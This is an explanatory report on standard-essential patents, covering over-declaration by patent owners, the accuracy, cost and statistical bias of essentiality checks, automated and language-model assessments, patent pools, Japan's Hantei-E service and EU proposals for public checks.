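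To test this, Bekkers and colleagues looked at how often later patents cited the declared ones. Inventors who build on a standard tend to cite the patents behind it, so a patent that becomes part of a standard should attract more citations. They matched each declared US patent with an undeclared one from the same field and application year that had the same number of citations two years before the declaration. Across all the standards bodies, declared patents gained 0.17 citations a year relative to their matches. Excluding ETSI's patents, the gain was 0.65. At ETSI, citations fell after declaration.

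Bekkers and colleagues conclude that ETSI's list probably contains more non-essential patents, which inventors lose interest in once the standard is settled. They support this explanation with a later study of ETSI declarations by Brachtendorf and colleagues, in which citations rose for patents whose wording resembled the standard and fell for those with less overlap. But ETSI differs from the other bodies in more than its listing rule. It also handles mobile phone standards, which have an active licensing market, so owners have more to gain from declaring many patents and more to lose by leaving one out.

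### Naming the right document

A declaration appears to be more reliable when the owner says which part of the standard each patent covers, instead of only listing its patents. Analysis Group's *Over-Declaration of Standard Essential Patents and Determinants of Essentiality* (2017) summarises a study by Robin Stitzing of Nokia and three economic consultants. They looked for characteristics that predicted whether experts would judge a patent declared to 4G essential. The best predictor was whether the owner had named a specific technical document rather than the standard as a whole.

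Written Description, a patent-law blog, adds that patents with longer claims were less likely to be essential. Each extra condition in a claim, like Halden's battery level, is one more thing the standard has to match. The owner's size and research spending made almost no practical difference.

Written Description's explanation is that companies know what their patents cover when they go into specifics, but include any patent that might be close when they declare to a whole standard. The reviewers may also have contributed to the result, because an engineer with limited time is more likely to find a match after being told which document to read. In either case, the detail is informative partly because it is optional. If ETSI made it compulsory, owners who had done no analysis would also have to name a document, and could name several.

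Some patent owners link each patent to many parts of a standard. Mallinson (2022), in *Research on SEP over-declarations*, counted how many technical specifications the ten largest 5G declarers had named for each patent. Ericsson named 1.2 on average, Huawei more than five and Sharp 8.4. Huawei had linked 2,061 patents to all seven of the most popular specifications. Few inventions are likely to be essential to so many parts of a standard, and Baron and Pohlmann's experts could confirm only a small share of such links.

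Sharp listed an average of 1.4 specifications per patent before the manufacturer Foxconn took it over, and 7.7 afterwards. Its high essentiality rate in Huawei's 4G study probably reflects mostly its earlier, more careful declarations.

### Caution or gaming?

Mallinson accuses some companies of "gaming" the system to look like leaders in technology, but says the paper did not investigate their motives. Mallinson has testified for Ericsson, whose declarations look careful in this count. Analysis Group's *Building a Foundation for Essentiality in Standard Essential Patents* attributes over-declaration to both the fear of losing enforceability and the wish for a better bargaining position.

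The popularity of blanket disclosures suggests that owners over-declare out of caution, since a declaration that names no patents is of little use to an owner who mainly wants to show off a long list. Yet companies that earn their money from licences or components were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to use blanket disclosures than companies that sell finished products. Bekkers and colleagues have no firm explanation for this difference, though the saving in search costs may be enough to explain it.

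Mallinson's figures are harder to explain by caution. The ten companies declared patents to the same standard under the same rules, but Sharp named seven times as many specifications per patent as Ericsson. The courts in the implied-waiver cases asked whether and when the owner had declared a patent, so naming extra specifications adds little protection. A company might name them to make a patent look more important or to make it harder to check. It might also be careless, if its patent department ticks the same boxes on every form to save time.

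Lawsuits contain more direct accusations. Besen quotes a complaint in which the computer and phone maker Lenovo alleges that the patent licensing company InterDigital declared thousands of patents regardless of whether they were essential. Lenovo, which has an obvious interest in making this claim, says the aim was to make the patents too expensive for licensees to assess. In an earlier case against Nokia, InterDigital dropped its claim of essentiality for 26 of 31 patents before trial. Over-declaration would explain this, but litigants also drop good claims to keep a trial manageable.

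Caution is enough to explain why a typical owner declares many patents that are not essential, but not why some owners over-declare so much more than others under the same rules.

An owner's internal files would be the best evidence of its motives, because they could show whether its engineers had ruled out any of the patents it declared. A cautious owner declares patents that its engineers consider unlikely to be essential, but has no reason to declare those they have ruled out. An owner's later conduct is also evidence. Once the patent office has narrowed a patent's claim so that it plainly no longer matches the standard, fear of losing the patent is no reason to keep it on the list. An owner that refused a free and easy chance to withdraw the patent would probably be keeping it there to raise its number of declared patents.

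Changes in the law could also help distinguish these motives. A ruling that penalizes owners for failing to declare patents should most affect cautious owners, while one that ties royalties to patent counts should affect those who pad their lists. But *Unwired Planet* and *TCL v Ericsson* came in 2017 and *Core Wireless* in 2018, so it would be hard to separate their effects.

Akins describes a proposal by the legal scholar Jorge Contreras that would make owners reveal more of their doubts about their patents. Owners would share a fixed total royalty according to how many patents each had registered, and anyone could challenge a patent. An owner that lost a challenge would give up more than the share it received for that patent. But an owner could instead register a doubtful patent as "possibly essential", which would earn a fraction of the normal share and be safe from challenge. A cautious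 owner should welcome that option for a patent with a 5 per cent chance of being essential, while an owner that wanted the full share would have to risk the penalty.

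## How accurate are independent essentiality checks, and what do they cost?

How well a penalty for false declarations works depends on how accurately a check can identify them. The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment that the European Commission paid for in 2019. Patent examiners spent about a day on each patent, and their verdicts matched those of a slower, more expensive check about three times in four. That is well above chance, but if only three in ten declared patents are essential, a check with these error rates passes more non-essential patents than essential ones.

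### The Commission's pilot experiment

Bekkers, Henkel and colleagues reported the experiment to the Commission in *Pilot Study for Essentiality Assessment of Standard Essential Patents* (2020), and Bekkers and colleagues published its main part in a 2022 journal paper. They wanted to know whether a check could be cheap enough to use on thousands of patents and still accurate enough to be useful.

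Six European patent offices lent the researchers twenty examiners who knew 3G and 4G technology. Each examiner received eight cases in random order. Each case contained a granted patent and the standards documents to which it might be essential. Half of the cases also included the owner's claim chart. The researchers removed the patent's number and its owner's name, and told the examiners not to look the patent up or discuss it with colleagues. Examiners had no time limit. They spent 7.7 hours per patent on average, and 16 hours or more on about a quarter of the cases.

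To score the verdicts, the researchers needed patents that had already been checked thoroughly. Courts have ruled on too few, so the researchers used the decisions of four patent pools, whose outside assessors typically spend two to three days on each patent. Pools publish the patents they accept but keep their rejections secret. Several owners agreed, under confidentiality agreements, to reveal which of their patents the pools had rejected and to share the claim charts they had submitted. These rejections were too few, so the researchers added similar patents that members of a 3G pool had declared to ETSI but that were missing from the pool's list. The examiners did not know that their answers would be compared with a reference.

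The analysis covers 109 valid assessments.

| Pool's decision | Examiner said essential | Examiner said not essential | Total | Examiner agreed with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 53 | 11 | 64 | 83% |
| Not essential | 17 | 28 | 45 | 62% |
| All | 70 | 39 | 109 | 74% |

The overall accuracy of 74 per cent combines two different rates. *Sensitivity*, the share of essential patents that a check confirms, was 83 per cent. *Specificity*, the share of non-essential patents that it rejects, was 62 per cent. The examiners therefore wrongly failed 17 per cent of the essential patents and wrongly passed 38 per cent of the others, a difference too large to put down to chance.

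One reason may be that finding a patent non-essential takes more work. An examiner can call a patent essential after finding a single claim that matches the standard, but has to rule out every claim before calling it non-essential. The examiners said the latter usually took more effort, especially without a claim chart.

Examiners agreed with the pool in 83 per cent of cases when they had a chart and 67 per cent when they did not. Nearly all of the improvement came from essential patents, of which examiners confirmed 30 of 32 with a chart and 23 of 32 without one. They rejected 13 of 20 non-essential patents with a chart and 15 of 25 without. These groups are too small to establish that charts help more with one kind of patent than the other, but the pattern makes sense. An owner draws up a chart to show that a patent matches the standard, so it helps an examiner more in finding a match than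 in discovering that there is none.

Examiners who felt sure of a verdict were no more likely to agree with the pool than those who felt unsure, so discarding the unsure answers would not improve the results. Examiners also did no better on their eighth patent than on their first, though eight may be too few to learn from.

One patent office preferred to ask its examiners whether the standard, if it had come out before the patent application, would have shown that the invention was not new, rather than whether the patent met ETSI's definition of essentiality. Examiners answer questions of this kind every day. Their verdicts matched the patent pools' in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for examiners who used ETSI's definition, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

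The 2020 report's total of 205 assessments by 28 people includes a smaller trial in which members of the research team, among them engineers and patent attorneys, also assessed patents. The researchers dropped 32 assessments because the assessors had not followed the instructions about which documents to consult, and another 22 because of doubts about five of the patents. That left 151, with 109 by examiners and 42 by the team. Without claim charts, the team agreed with the pools 70 per cent of the time. The report's best result, 84 per cent, comes from the 38 cases in which examiners had a chart and used ETSI's definition. The 83 per cent above covers all 52 cases with a chart.

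### How far the results can be trusted

The pools' decisions are a good but imperfect reference. Some non-essential patents may get in, because a pool with more patents can justify higher royalties, and an owner can talk to the assessor and appeal against a rejection. Other members have a reason to resist additions, though, since each one reduces their share. Bekkers and colleagues therefore describe their results as consistency with the pools rather than accuracy, and point out that even the pools' own assessors might not reach the same verdicts twice.

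The five excluded patents are a more serious problem. The pools had accepted none of them, and on each one at least three-quarters of the assessors had disagreed with the reference. The researchers had grounds for doubt, since assessors had reported problems such as suspecting that the relevant passage was in a document they had not received. But excluding patents partly because the assessors got them "wrong" makes the assessors look more accurate. Restoring the examiners' 19 verdicts on these patents would lower the specificity from 62 to about 52 per cent at best, although the 2022 paper reports that restoring the patents does not change which findings are statistically significant. The two publications also describe the five patents differently. The 2020 report places all of them among the patents that the researchers had picked as probable non-members, which a pool may never have examined,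 while the 2022 paper says that pools had rejected two.

Other features of the experiment made the examiners look worse than they might in practice. An owner pays to submit a patent to a pool and first draws up a claim chart, so even the patents that pools reject are ones their owners thought would pass. Pools told the researchers they reject between almost none and 10 per cent of submissions. An ordinary list of declared patents includes many easier cases, such as patents on features that the standard dropped. The examiners also had to work alone and could not question the owner. For these reasons, Bekkers and colleagues consider their results a lower bound.

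The specificity estimate is also based on only 45 non-essential cases, which gives it a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because several examiners assessed the same patents and are likely to have made the same mistakes on difficult ones.

The 73 per cent agreement that Mallinson found between two of TCL's experts offers a rough comparison. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, because it needs no reference. If each expert had the same chance *a* of being right about any patent, and their errors were unrelated, they would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

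*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.73

This gives an *a* of about 84 per cent. But two people who work for the same client under the same instructions probably make some of the same errors. These raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the true figure could be lower.

### What a check costs

The price of a check depends mostly on how long a skilled person spends on it. Bekkers and colleagues found that many commercial studies and studies for court cases cost between €300 and €1,000 per patent, with a few as high as €9,000. Pools charge €5,000 to €10,000 for a European patent. The pilot falls in between, at about €2,400 to €3,200 per assessment if its examiners had charged what pools pay their attorneys. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

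| Kind of check | Time per patent | Cost per patent |
|---|---|---|
| TCL's study | 20 minutes | $100 |
| Many commercial and court studies | – | €300–1,000 |
| Pilot experiment | 7.7 hours | €2,400–3,200, at pool attorneys' rates |
| Patent pools, for a European patent | 2–3 days | €5,000–10,000 |
| Ericsson's claim charts for the TCL case | 50 hours | – |

Prices also vary by country. One pool charges twice as much for an American patent as for a European one, and ten times as much as for a Chinese one. The Japan Patent Office has offered an opinion on essentiality for ¥40,000 (about €300), but this covers only a fraction of the cost, because three of its judges would need several days between them to write one. *A Framework for Graph-Conditioned Hierarchical Shapley Attribution in Patent Valuation* (2026) proposes a largely computerised way to value patents, but still marks essentiality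 verification as the most expensive step.

Thoroughly checking every patent declared to standards bodies would cost about $1 billion, based on Baron and Pohlmann's figure of about 200,000 patents and a price of $5,000 each. Spending eight hours on each patent, as the pilot did, would take more than a million hours of skilled work and, at the pilot's rate of agreement, misclassify about 50,000 patents. Mallinson estimates that checking one patent from each of the 60,000 families declared to ETSI for mobile phone standards could cost $600 million at the pools' highest price. Anyone who wants to know how many patents are essential therefore has to accept quicker checks or check only a sample.

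### Why imperfect checks overstate low essentiality rates

One might expect the errors of a quick check to cancel out over thousands of patents. They don't when most of the patents are non-essential, because there are then far more opportunities to pass a patent wrongly than to fail one wrongly. Let *b* be the *base rate*, the share of declared patents that are truly essential. The share that a check finds essential is

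found rate = sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)

The first term counts essential patents that pass, and the second counts non-essential patents that pass. The formula holds for any check with a yes-or-no result, including a test of an AI developer's safety claim.

Mallinson gives an example in which 300 of 1,000 declared patents are essential. A check with the pilot's error rates would pass 249 of those (83 per cent) and 266 of the other 700 (38 per cent). It would therefore count 515 patents as essential, a rate of 51.5 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent.

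The distortion is worse when essential patents are rarer. If only 100 of the 1,000 patents are essential, the check passes 83 of them and 342 of the 900 others. The measured rate is then 42.5 per cent, more than four times the true rate, and only about one in five of the patents that pass is essential. Rejections are much more reliable. Of the 575 patents the check rejects, 558 (97 per cent) are non-essential.

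| True essentiality rate | Found rate | Confirmed patents that are essential | Rejected patents that are non-essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.5% | 20% | 97% |
| 30% | 51.5% | 48% | 89% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 69% | 78% |

With these error rates, the check would find 38 per cent of declared patents essential even if none were, and 83 per cent if all were. It would overstate any true rate below 69 per cent.

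This matters most when owners divide royalties by counting confirmed patents. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, has declared 100 patents and a rival has declared 500. Each owns 50 essential patents, so they should receive equal shares. If the industry counted unchecked declarations, the rival would get 83 per cent of the money. If examiners checked both companies' patents with the pilot's error rates, Halden could expect about 60 confirmed patents and the rival about 212, so the rival would still get 78 per cent.

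### What a single verdict is worth

A licensee may care less about totals than about whether one particular patent is essential. A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a verdict should change the licensee's estimate of that. It is the probability of the verdict if the patent is essential, divided by the probability of the same verdict if it is not. With the pilot's figures, the ratio is 0.83/0.38, or about 2.2, for a pass and 0.17/0.62, or about 0.27, for a fail. A ratio of 1 would mean the verdict carried no information.

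The licensee multiplies the ratio by the odds it would have given before the check. Suppose the meter maker from the earlier example thinks that 30 per cent of patents like Halden's are essential, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. If the patent passes, the odds rise to 0.94, or a probability of 48 per cent, and the meter maker should still regard the question as open. If the patent fails, the odds drop to 0.12, or a probability of about 10 per cent, and the meter maker has good reason to ask Halden for better evidence.

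Claim charts raise the ratio for a pass from about 1.8 to 2.7 and lower the ratio for a fail from about 0.47 to 0.10. A fail from an examiner who has read the owner's best case for a patent is therefore strong evidence that the patent is not essential, while a pass is only modest evidence that it is. The figures for fails rest on very few cases, since examiners with charts wrongly failed only two essential patents.

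Repeating the check would help if the second examiner's errors were unrelated to the first's. Passing both checks would then raise a patent's chance of being essential from 30 per cent to about 67 per cent, because the combined likelihood ratio would be 2.2 × 2.2, or nearly 5. But the five patents that the pilot excluded suggest that examiners often go wrong on the same patents, which would make a second pass less informative.

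### Correcting the count

Bekkers and colleagues recognised the inflation in their 2020 report. They gave a milder example, in which assessors err on 10 per cent of patents of either kind and a true rate of 30 per cent reads as 34 per cent, and they suggested correcting for it statistically. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

*b* = (found rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

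For a found rate of 51.5 per cent and the pilot's error rates, the correction gives (0.515 − 0.38)/0.45, or 30 per cent, which matches the true rate. It corrects the total but does not identify which patents were wrongly confirmed.

Correcting the found rate also depends heavily on knowing the error rates. The pilot's margin of error allows a specificity from about 48 to 76 per cent. If a check found 51.5 per cent of patents essential, the true share would be 47 per cent at the top of that range and zero at the bottom.

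The pilot's error rates cannot simply be applied to other studies either. If a check passes essential patents more often than non-essential ones, the share it finds essential cannot be lower than its rate of false passes. The pilot's examiners would therefore have found at least 38 per cent of any large set of patents essential, even if none were. TCL's experts found 37.3 per cent, and PA Consulting's earlier 4G study found 35.2 per cent, so these reviewers must have wrongly passed a smaller share of non-essential patents than the pilot's examiners did, despite working faster. The most likely explanation is that ordinary declared patents include many that are easy to reject. Mallinson's figure of 51.5 per cent is therefore correct as arithmetic but probably overstates the inflation in a check of ordinary declarations.

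Slower studies tend to report lower essentiality rates, as one would expect if careful checking removes patents wrongly judged essential. Mallinson cites work by David Cooper, the expert in *Unwired Planet*, who spent eleven hours per patent and found 12 per cent of 4G patents and 8 per cent of 5G patents essential. IPlytics spent nine hours per patent and found 25 and 15 per cent, about twice Cooper's rates. Two extra hours are unlikely to account for so large a difference, so Cooper probably also applied a stricter test.

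### The error from checking only a sample

Checking a random sample saves money but adds an error of its own, because the sample may happen to contain more or fewer essential patents than the portfolio it comes from. If the checks are perfect, the standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* patents is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a sample of 30 patents and a true rate of 30 per cent, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 14 to 46 per cent.

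In a 2016 report for the Commission, Charles River Associates claimed far more precision. Mallinson quotes the firm as saying that a sample of 30 patents would place the true rate between 27 and 33 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. By the formula above, that precision requires about 900 patents. Baron and Pohlmann call this a disagreement over how to apply basic statistics, but Mallinson's calculation is correct.

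A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the bias from imperfect checks. If the true rate were 10 per cent, a sample of 3,000 patents checked with the pilot's error rates would give a found rate within about two points of 42.5 per cent. The last step in correcting this bias is to divide by 0.45, which more than doubles any random error in the found rate. With a sample of 30 patents and a true rate of 30 per cent, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 40 points either way, too wide to be useful.

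Measuring a true rate of 30 per cent to within three points would take about 900 perfect checks, or about 5,300 checks of the pilot's quality even if the pilot's error rates were known exactly. The 5,300 pilot-quality checks would cost at least €12.7 million, while 900 of the pools' checks, if treated as perfect, would cost at most €9 million. The pools do make mistakes, so their real advantage is smaller, but cheaper checks can cost more in total for the same precision if their errors are large enough.

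### Automated checks

Software could avoid the trade-off between cost and sample size by checking every declared patent. In an early attempt, *Truly Standard-Essential Patents?*, Harhoff, Brachtendorf and Gaessler (2020) measured how closely a patent's wording resembled that of a standard. They tested their software against the verdicts of TCL's experts on 402 patents. Bekkers and colleagues report that it identified only 40 of the 166 patents the experts had judged essential (24 per cent), but correctly labelled 216 of the other 236 as non-essential (92 per cent).

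By the measure above, a pass from this software has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, slightly better than a pass from the pilot's examiners. A fail has a ratio of 0.83, so it is almost no evidence that a patent is not essential. Bekkers and colleagues envisaged using software to screen out hopeless patents before people examined the rest. Such a screen must let nearly all the essential patents through, but this software would have discarded three-quarters of them. Some of its apparent errors may have been the experts' own, since they had spent only about 20 minutes on each patent. Harhoff acknowledged the method's "limited accuracy" but thought it could still help to estimate each company's share of essential patents.

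Comparing words has weaknesses. Patent attorneys and engineers describe the same thing differently, and a standard may require a technique without mentioning it. An owner could also copy the standard's vocabulary into its patent claims. Large language models should handle the first two problems better because they can follow a technical argument instead of only matching its words, so the early system's 24 per cent is a poor guide to what software can do now.

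Researchers and companies have begun to use language models to check essentiality. *Assessing the standard-essentiality of 5G technology patents* tested four of them with prompts of differing complexity. LexisNexis, which now offers the IPlytics database, sells an essentiality score based on a language model, with reasons for each element of a patent claim. The company says it refines the model using error analysis, expert reviews and feedback from patent owners. That feedback could bias the model towards finding patents essential, because owners have more reason to complain when it rejects an essential patent than when it accepts one that is not essential. A literature search found no independent measurement of the sensitivity or specificity of language models on this task.

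Measuring the accuracy of automated checks will be difficult because it takes a large set of patents already known to be essential or not. IPWatchdog's *Where AI Works Well and Where it Doesn’t in Predicting Standard Essentiality*, written when ChatGPT was new, argued that no such set existed. It reported that one patent pool, Alium, had trained its software on thousands of patents that people had reviewed only cursorily. Software trained that way will tend to reproduce the reviewers' leniency. And if a model became more accurate than the reviewers whose classifications were used to test it, its correct answers would count as errors wherever it disagreed with them.

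### Can anyone count essential patents reliably?

Mallinson (2021), in *Perils of sampling SEPs*, argued that imperfect checks overstate essentiality rates when the true rates are low, and called the official use of patent counts an "impetuous leap of faith". The pilot's examiners passed non-essential patents more often than Mallinson had assumed, which strengthened this argument. Mallinson concluded that counts would remain too unreliable to set royalties unless thousands of patents for each standard were checked very thoroughly. Mallinson (2025), in *UKIPO SEP consultation*, argued similarly against British proposals to divide royalties by patent count.

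Mallinson does not object to thorough checks on a few patents to find out whether a product maker needs a licence from a company, though such checks do not show how much the maker should pay. One valid essential patent is enough to oblige the maker to take a licence, and if 10 per cent of the company's declared patents are essential, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one.

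Baron and Pohlmann accept that quick checks are biased but draw a different conclusion, recommending thorough checks on random samples for companies with large portfolios. Their reason is that errors of judgement can favour a particular company, whereas sampling error does not. A lenient reviewer who rejects only clear failures will help an owner of broad patents whose essentiality is hard to settle, while a strict reviewer will help an owner of narrow patents drafted to match the standard. They also consider Mallinson's demand for precision severe. Mallinson wants a margin of no more than 15 per cent of the rate, which for a rate of 10 per cent means a range of 8.5 to 11.5 per cent. That takes about 1,500 patents if the checks are perfect, and Mallinson puts the number near 3,000 after allowing for disagreement between assessors.

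Bekkers and colleagues are more hopeful about checking patents one by one. They expect accuracy to rise when examiners specialise, work in teams and can question the patent owner, and when either side can appeal. This is reasonable, but the pilot did not test any of these conditions.

All three have ties to companies with a stake in the answer. Mallinson has testified for Ericsson, which earns money from its patents. Bekkers has testified for Apple, HTC and TCL, and two co-authors on the 2022 paper have done paid work for phone makers. Baron's research centre has received money from Qualcomm and Intel, and Pohlmann's company sells essentiality data. These ties don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat.

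Much of the dispute is about how accurate a count has to be. The judge in *TCL v Ericsson* accepted the $100 checks, with adjustments, because they only had to give a workable estimate of the total and had "no need to be as precise as a licensing pool must be". A count that is wrong by a third may still be better than the raw number of declarations. It is harder to defend when it determines each owner's share of a fixed sum, because its errors then give a larger share to those who declared the most non-essential patents.

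Neither side knows how often a given check wrongly passes ordinary declared patents. To measure this, someone would have to check a random sample of declarations quickly, then have assessors working to patent-pool standards re-examine some of the passes and some of the failures. Cooper came close to this in *Unwired Planet*, but re-examined only patents that had already passed.

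## Which systems for checking patents have worked, and which have failed?

Patent owners regularly pay patent pools thousands of euros to check a single patent. In April 2018 Japan's patent office began offering an opinion on the same question for about €300, but by the end of 2020 nobody had asked for one. The European Union began working on a public system of checks in 2017 but dropped the plan in 2025, before the system opened. Price does not explain this pattern. It has more to do with what an owner gains if a patent passes and loses if it fails, and with whether anyone can make the owner take part.

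### Patent pools

Patent pools check patents partly because of competition law. Companies that license their patents together at a single price can look like a cartel. Competition authorities accept this if the patents are complements, meaning that a product maker needs all of them, but not if they are substitutes that the maker could choose between. Essential patents are always complements, because anyone who follows the standard needs every one. Bekkers and colleagues interviewed the administrators of five pools in 2019 and found that none relied on samples, and that several administrators believed the law obliges a pool to check every patent it includes.

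Patent pool members also have a financial reason to keep non-essential patents out. Nearly all pools divide royalties by how many confirmed patents each member has, so admitting a non-essential patent reduces the other members' income.

An owner who joins a patent pool submits at least one granted patent with a claim chart for a particular version of the standard. The pool sends both to an outside specialist, usually a law firm in the country that granted the patent, and avoids firms that work for or against the owner. Some pools use a network of 26 law firms in 23 countries. The specialist tests the owner's argument instead of searching the whole standard for a match, and writes a confidential report. Most pools publish a list of the patents that passed, but none publishes the failures because administrators fear that the owner's opponents would use them in court.

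Much of the filtering happens before a patent reaches the pool. Halden, the invented company with the battery-saving patent, would notice the mismatch while drawing up its chart and could avoid paying the fee.

Most pools let an owner appeal against a rejection. Some pools then hire a different assessor without mentioning the earlier rejection, while others go back to the first assessor with a better chart or more documents. Some pools also allow licensees or other members to contest a pass, but members rarely do, because they do not want to provoke a "challenge war" in which their own patents would be challenged. Members therefore do less to keep weak patents out than their financial interest would suggest.

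Appeals in a patent pool correct wrongful rejections far more often than wrongful approvals. The pool has little reason to contest a wrongful approval, since a larger collection of patents can justify a higher royalty. Many assessors work for several pools over their careers, and one who depends on that work might hesitate to reject too many patents, though this is only a suspicion. Competition rules and outside assessors limit this leniency but don't remove it.

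Pools also cover only part of the market. They check only the patents their members choose to submit, and some cap the number of patents per member. A pool's list can show that a phone maker needs a licence from a particular company, but not how many essential patents exist or which non-members' patents are essential.

### Japan's unused opinion service

Since 1959 the Japan Patent Office has given advisory opinions, called *Hantei*, on whether a product falls within the scope of a patent or a similar right. It receives 50 to 100 requests a year. In April 2018 it added a version, *Hantei-E*, for judging whether a patent is essential to a standard. There is no real product to examine, so the applicant has to describe a "virtual object", an imaginary product with the features the standard makes indispensable. A panel of three administrative judges then decides whether the patent covers that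 object. If it does, anyone who follows the standard infringes the patent.

The office had received no requests by March 2020, and its original rules were much of the reason. Only a party arguing that the patent was essential could apply, which shut out most licensees, since they usually want to show the opposite. The two sides also had to disagree about whether the patent was essential. The office would publish their documents, which could expose negotiations that both had promised to keep confidential. It did not consider patents on optional features, and it examined one patent at a time, although licensing talks often cover hundreds.

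In mid-2019 the office removed several of these obstacles. It accepted optional features, allowed applicants to ask for confidentiality, and let a licensee seek an opinion that a patent is not essential. Proving that in full would require searching the entire standard, so the office told licensees to build the virtual object from the passages cited in the owner's claim chart. If the patent doesn't match the passages that its owner considers the best match, the two sides have little left to dispute.

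Nobody had used the revised service by 31 December 2020, according to *Japan*, a review of it by the lawyer Abe. Abe suggests that patent owners see little point in an opinion on essentiality unless nothing else is in dispute. Licensees could gain from a favourable opinion, but they fear that asking for one would prompt the owner to sue. Managing IP's *The strategic acquisition and utilisation of SEPs* reports that the Japanese government's 2021 intellectual property plan included publicising the service. The patent office still provided for the service in December 2023, when it revised the relevant chapter of its manual, *標準必須性に係る判断のための判定* (2023). A literature search found no count of requests after 2020.

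The ordinary Hantei has the same fee, the same kind of panel and the same lack of legal force, and the office publishes those opinions too. It still attracts dozens of patent cases a year, so none of these features can be enough to deter everyone. Demand probably differs because disputes over licensing for standards concern whole portfolios and their price, and the parties conduct them under confidentiality agreements. Some parties may also have used the ordinary service instead, because the office advises them to do so when a product already exists.

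### Which patents should a public system check?

A public system could check every declared patent, only those that owners select, or the owners' selection plus a random sample of the rest. Bekkers and colleagues compared nine scenarios for the European Commission and considered these three the most promising. *Essentiality Checks for Potential SEPs*, a study by Baron that the Commission published alongside its 2023 proposal, examined similar designs. IPlytics, which sells essentiality data, held the contract for the study.

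| Patents that assessors check | Bekkers and colleagues | Baron | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every declared patent | Scenario B | Option B | Cost, and too few assessors |
| Patents that owners select | Scenario D | Option A | No estimate of the total number of essential patents |
| Owners' selection plus a random sample | Scenario F | Option C | No verdict on most individual patents |

Checking every patent does not depend on the owners' cooperation, but it takes so much skilled labour that Bekkers and colleagues rated its feasibility as low. Checks at the owner's request are cheaper because owners leave out weak patents and supply claim charts, but they give assessors no information about companies that don't request them.

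Baron's version of owner selection adds a strong reason to take part. Each owner could submit up to 50 patents per standard, and could sue in EU courts over the use of a standard only with patents that had passed the check. Courts would also presume that these patents were essential. Baron expected the owners of about 200 portfolios to take part.

How carefully owners would choose which patents to submit depends on what happens to a patent that fails. If failure has no consequence, an owner should submit a patent whenever the value of a pass, multiplied by the chance of passing, exceeds the price of the check. Baron's calculations give an essential patent an 83 per cent chance of passing and a non-essential one a 38 per cent chance. If a confirmed patent is worth €50,000 to its owner and a check costs €5,000, submitting a non-essential patent has an expected value of €19,000 before the fee,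 so the owner gains on average even if it knows that the patent is not essential.

Publishing failed checks would make owners more careful about which patents they submit, because a patent that has publicly failed may be worth less than one that nobody has checked. Baron estimated that owners would submit 3,550 patents if failures stayed secret and 3,000 if they became public. If a quarter of declared patents are essential, publication would raise the share of submissions that pass only slightly, from about 59 to 61 per cent. These figures are Baron's judgements about how companies would behave, since no such system has ever run.

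The results would be weakest for small portfolios. Baron assumed that if failures were kept secret, 150 small owners would submit about 12 patents each with no prior selection. If a quarter of those 1,800 patents were essential, Baron's pass rates imply that about 370 essential patents and about 510 non-essential ones would pass. More than half of the small owners' confirmed patents would then be wrongly presumed essential.

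### What random sampling adds

A random sample provides evidence about the patents that an owner would rather not submit. If Halden registers 500 patents and 40 per cent of a random sample pass, the register would credit it with about 200. If the checks are perfect, Halden gains nothing by registering another 100 non-essential patents, because its pass rate falls enough to offset the higher total. With imperfect checks at Baron's pass rates, each extra non-essential patent would still add 0.38 of a patent to Halden's expected count.

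Baron considered giving the pass rate more weight to remove this reward. The credited number would be

credited patents = (pass rate)^*α* × registered patents, with *α* greater than 1

Suppose one company registers 1,000 patents and 40 per cent pass, while another registers 2,000 and 20 per cent pass. An ordinary estimate gives each company 400. If *α* is 2, the first gets 160 and the second gets 80, so the first receives two-thirds of any royalties they split. Owners would then have a reason to check their patents before registering them.

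Appeals protect owners in a patent pool but would distort an estimate based on a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled patents are essential, about 52 pass at Baron's pass rates, and 5 of the essential ones wrongly fail. Successful appeals for those 5 would correct their individual verdicts but raise the count to 57, further from the true 30. Baron therefore recommended allowing appeals for patents that owners select, where a failure stops them from suing, but not for those in the random sample.

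Baron estimated how much three forms of sampling would cost on top of checking the owners' selections. The estimates assume €10,000 per check, half of which is companies' spending on following up the result, and about €4,000 per new claim chart. At €10,000 each, checking all of the roughly 60,000 patents Baron expected in a full register would cost €600 million, excluding claim charts.

| Form of sampling | Extra checks | Direct cost of the first round | Possible cost of extra patent filings |
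|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 patents from each of the 10 to 20 largest portfolios | 4,750–9,500 | €72.5–142 million | €240–480 million |
| 100 to 200 patents from each large portfolio, and a share of smaller ones | 7,000–12,000 | €104–177 million | Little or none |
| Samples of similar size, with extra weight on the pass rate | 4,500–7,000 | €169–207 million | €240–960 million |

After the first round, each cost would recur every year at about a tenth of these amounts. The last column reflects the extra patents that companies would file if the number of confirmed patents became the usual measure of a portfolio's value.

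Baron put the benefits for licensing at €20 million to €40 million a year at most, and concluded that only the smaller, cheaper samples could be viable without a deeper change in how companies value patents. These samples are imprecise, and one of 100 patents might show only that between 40 and 60 per cent are essential. But the two sides in court cases have disagreed about the number of essential patents by a factor of three to six, so even a rough estimate would narrow the dispute.

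For these sums, Baron assumed that the system would not change the total royalties that product makers pay, but cautioned that any real shift in bargaining power would probably outweigh every other effect in the study. A system that raised or lowered royalties would have created large winners and losers. Nobody could have said whether society as a whole had gained, because there was no conclusive evidence on whether current royalties are too high or too low.

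### The European Union's proposal

The Commission said in 2017 that declared patents should face reliable scrutiny, and commissioned the pilot experiment as a first step. Bekkers and colleagues reported in 2020 that many patent owners, product makers and courts wanted better information about essentiality. They also warned that support for a particular design would become clear only after someone had chosen one.

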